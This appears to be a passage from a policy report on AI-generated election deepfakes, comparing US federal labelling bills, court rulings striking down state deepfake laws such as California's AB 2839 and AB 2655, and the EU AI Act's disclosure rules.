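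A deepfake may do harm even if viewers don't believe it. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings about them. Sandra Cai, whose company sells deepfake detection, similarly argued that viewers have already formed an impression by the time they start to doubt. If they are right, a label could correct viewers' beliefs without undoing the harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how long the feeling lasts or whether it affects a vote.

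No one appears to have measured whether AI-generated content changed votes in the 2026 midterms. Researchers could show an AI ad to one randomly chosen group of voters and not to another, then compare whom each group supports. To isolate the effect of AI, they would also need a third group that saw the same attack in an ordinary ad. If the Talarico video moved voters, for example, his old posts might have done so just as well in plain text.

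Before the vote on 3 November, the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026) quoted the concerns of Thessalia Merivaki, who studies elections at Georgetown University. She said that generative AI had made false information easier to produce and spread than one or two years earlier, and she worried that people would use it to confuse voters close to election day. No study published since the vote has been found that settles whether this happened. A month is a short time for such research, so the lack of studies is not evidence that the fakes had no effect.

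Fear of fakes may also do harm. Kreps warned that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* raises the possibility that alarmist talk about AI and elections reduces trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

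## Laws to label or restrict AI-generated content

Romanoff said little to the Senate about law, and most of what he said was descriptive. In his written testimony, he reported that many House bills aimed to counter deepfakes, that the subject was among the most popular in state legislatures, and that President Biden had just signed an executive order covering synthetic media. Besides the missing definition, he raised the role of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He did not say whether a platform that carries a deepfake should keep that protection. He endorsed no bill in the testimony, and no endorsement elsewhere has been found.

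Romanoff's summary made Biden's order sound stronger than it was. He said it directed the Commerce Department to trace the origin of content, mark and identify artificial content, and restrict AI systems from depicting child sexual abuse. Section 4.5 of the order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the department to report on methods for these tasks and then write guidance. The section did not require private companies to mark their output. Romanoff also said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, would instruct federal agencies on labelling their own content. The order assigned that job to the Office of Management and Budget, which had to consult the Commerce Department and NIST.

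The order allowed 240 days for the report, 180 more for the guidance and another 180 for the instructions to agencies. If each office had used all its time, the instructions would have been due in June 2025. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* records a first draft in April 2024. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms.

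### Who has to act

Legislators have four main options, which differ in who carries the duty:

- Developers mark what their AI tools produce. A few companies make the most popular tools, so a rule for them covers a great deal of content without relying on users to do anything.
- Platforms keep the marks and show them. A hidden mark does nothing for viewers if the platform drops it or never displays it.
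- Campaigns disclose AI in their advertisements. They know whether they used it, so nobody needs a detector, and regulators can usually find them.
- The state bans deceptive deepfakes of candidates near a vote, when there may be no time to correct a false impression.

AGORA's *AI Labeling Act* (2023) and the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) set out two versions of the same proposal in full. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* summarises the COPIED Act, and the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a House bill. Inside Political Law (2024) describes the AI Transparency in Elections Act and the early state bans, including Texas's.

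| Measure | Who must act | Exemptions | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Labeling Act, 2023 | Developers and companies that license their tools | Content whose meaning AI did not materially change | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lapsed |
| AI Labeling Act, 2026 | Developers and large platforms | Internal research. Libraries, good-faith testers and police have exemptions from the tampering ban | FTC, federal and state attorneys general, and harmed developers or platforms | Before Congress |
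| COPIED Act, 2025 | AI tool providers and platforms | None in the sponsors' summary | FTC, state attorneys general and content owners | Before Congress |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, 2026 | Developers and platforms, under NIST standards | None in the sponsors' summary | FTC, according to a supporter | Before Congress |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act, 2024 | Political advertisers | Immaterial alterations | Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Lapsed |
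| Texas's ban, 2019 | Anyone who makes and publishes a deepfake video to sway an election | Videos published more than 30 days before the vote | Prosecutors | State law |

None of the three pending bills is known to have had a floor vote. They will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Marks from developers, labels from platforms

The 2023 AI Labeling Act would have covered images, video, audio and text. It would have required developers to prohibit users from removing labels and to end access for those who did, but it would not have required platforms to label anything.

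The 2026 version covers less content but requires more of the companies. It applies only to images, video and audio whose meaning to a reasonable person was changed by AI. A reasonable person must also believe that AI did not make the content. A photo with a retouched blemish needs no label, nor does an obviously fake picture of a senator riding a dragon. For content that meets both conditions, the developer must add a visible label and a machine-readable record of the tool, its version, and the date and time, though the record need not identify the user. The developer must also ensure that a tool for detecting the content is available.

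Platforms with at least 10 million monthly American users, or more than $1.5 billion in yearly revenue, must then label any content that carries such a record, and must not remove it. They must also make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage someone gains by falsely calling real footage AI-generated.

The bill's supporters describe it as broader than it is. In the Office of Senator John Curtis' *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, Senator Brian Schatz says that any digital content made by AI should carry a label. The Authors Guild praises the bill for helping readers know whether a human wrote what they are reading, but under the 2026 text a working group would only make recommendations on written material. The sponsors' best example is a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which set off a dip in the stock market in May 2023. This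 falls under the fourth of Romanoff's five risks, and a label applied quickly might well have helped.

The platform has no duty when a fake has lost its record or never had one. The bill tries to deter people from removing records by banning tools built for that purpose, with damages of up to $25,000 per violation and triple that for repeat offenders. But its ban on distributing unlabelled fakes applies to people who act "for financial benefit", so a political group that crops out the label to win votes could argue that it gained no money. A candidate whose face appears in the fake could not sue under the bill, because it gives the private right of action to developers and platforms.

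The COPIED Act is mainly about who controls creative work. It would let journalists and artists attach provenance records to their work, would ban others from removing those records, and would forbid training AI on that work without permission. For elections, the ban on removal matters most, since it would protect a broadcaster's signature on genuine footage. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act leaves more to NIST, which would write guidelines for watermarks, digital fingerprints and labels. Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, named political advertising as a reason for the bill.

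### Campaign disclosures and state bans

The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a clear notice on certain political communications that AI had created or materially altered. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced the bill, which expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

Federal agencies have filled only part of the gap. According to Inside Political Law, the FEC first deadlocked, then voted unanimously in August 2023 to take public comment on whether to write a rule. In September 2024 it decided against one, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate applies regardless of the technology used. That ban is much narrower than a disclosure rule. The FCC went further with its ruling on AI voices in robocalls, which 26 state attorneys general supported, but that ruling does not cover videos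 on social media.

States have done most of the legislating. By late 2025, 28 had passed laws on deepfakes in election messages, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Some states have several; WashU Law's *Political Media* lists three for California. The early laws in Texas, Minnesota and California generally covered the last one to three months before a vote and required intent to influence the election or damage the candidate's reputation. Texas chose 30 days, and its offence covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice on the telephone.

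### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he labelled the video a parody and Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it anyway. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes. The social network X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later filed their own suits.

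One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who spread deepfakes. Its restrictions applied for 120 days before an election and sometimes for 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It covered altered media that a reasonable person would take as authentic and that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Parody was lawful only if it was labeled.

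Judge John Mendez, who sits on the federal trial court for eastern California, struck down the law in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). The law singled out speech about elections and punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. California therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, by showing that the law served a compelling interest and restricted speech as little as possible.

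California met the first part of the test because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the fake Biden robocall. It failed the second part because he saw several less restrictive alternatives. The state could limit the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or to lies that actually intimidate voters. It could let only the injured candidate sue, or rely on fact-checking and existing laws such as defamation. California's expert answered that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that crowd-sourced corrections on social media already work at scale.

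The distinction between voting procedure and campaign messages is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone drafting a new law. A narrow law could ban the robocall's false claim about voting in the primary. The synthetic Talarico video gave no voting instructions, so a law against it would have to overcome the objections that defeated AB 2839.

Mendez did not accept mandatory labels on parody as a compromise either. The required text was so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who sees it. A video of a politician demanding open borders, for example, might please her supporters. When he asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position.

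The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had defended AB 2839 in a brief announced in the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025). The brief compared the law to long-standing laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. The comparison fairly answers the claim that any ban on deepfakes is censorship, because nobody has a general right to pose as someone else. But the order records a concession that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws, and Mendez thought it covered satire.

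The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down for a different reason. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that Section 230 overrides the law, and did not decide whether the law also violated free speech. This partly answers the question Romanoff left with the senators, because it means a state cannot make platforms responsible for users' deepfakes in this way. Congress has more freedom to do so because Section 230 is a federal statute that it can change. But the 2026 AI Labeling Act never mentions Section 230, so platforms could still argue that Section 230 protects them.

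The first ruling stops California from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the people and companies that sued. The second protects only X and Rumble, although California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other online platforms. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state has since asked a federal appeals court to revive AB 2655. No decision on that appeal has surfaced.

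Other federal judges have ruled similarly. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on recklessly distributing deceptive election advertisements, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the law overly broad and the ruling a victory for satire.

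Montana's case is more awkward for supporters of labels. Its law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three candidates complained after a political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. In September 2026 a judge barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee while the case continues. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarises the judge's reasoning, which matches Mendez's, that the state had a compelling interest but the law was not narrow enough.

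So a disclosure rule may be unconstitutional even if it lets the speaker go on speaking. The federal labelling bills have a better chance of surviving a challenge than these state laws, because they cover realistic AI content on any subject and don't single out attacks on candidates. But they still compel speech, and Mendez's order cites precedent that applies strict scrutiny even to rules that only require disclosure, when the speech isn't commercial. The president has also taken up this objection, in an order that tells officials to identify state AI laws that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment (White House, 2025). The order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws.

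### Honest users, foreign fakes and missed labels

If criminals avoid tools that mark their output, as Romanoff expected, the burden of a labelling law falls on everyone else. For example, a commercial tool would label a teacher's reconstruction of a historical speech, but a fraudster could make unlabelled content with a private copy of an open model. The 2026 bill reduces this burden slightly by letting the FTC exempt trivial content.

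The objection is weaker for elections than for fraud. Most of the well-known fakes of 2026 came from campaigns and political groups that put their names on them and have lawyers to tell them the rules. A disclosure law would bind them. It would have done less about Steve Kramer, who planned to stay anonymous for a month, and it would do nothing about a scammer.

Laws against fakes are harder to enforce when the people making them are abroad. An American prosecutor can do little about an operator in Tehran, and a 30-day ban does not deter someone who will never stand trial. Duties on developers and platforms work better against foreign operators, who often rely on American services, as the Iranians who used ChatGPT did. But the 2026 bill would not have required a label on the Iranians' fabricated articles, because it does not cover text.

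Labels also have to be noticed, and the one on the Talarico video was in small type. The 2023 bill addressed this with a detailed definition of "clear and conspicuous". The notice had to stand out by its size, contrast and time on screen, and a video needed both a spoken and a written notice. The 2026 bill uses the same phrase without that definition.

Courts may reject a larger label. Mendez cited an earlier ruling that a warning covering 20% of an advertisement was too burdensome. Legislators therefore need a label large enough for voters to notice but small enough for judges to accept. They have little evidence about what size would meet both requirements, and there may be no workable size for satire.

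The European Union has settled this conflict differently. Its AI Act requires developers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Works that are clearly satire or art need only a notice that does not spoil the work. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers gave developers of tools already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.
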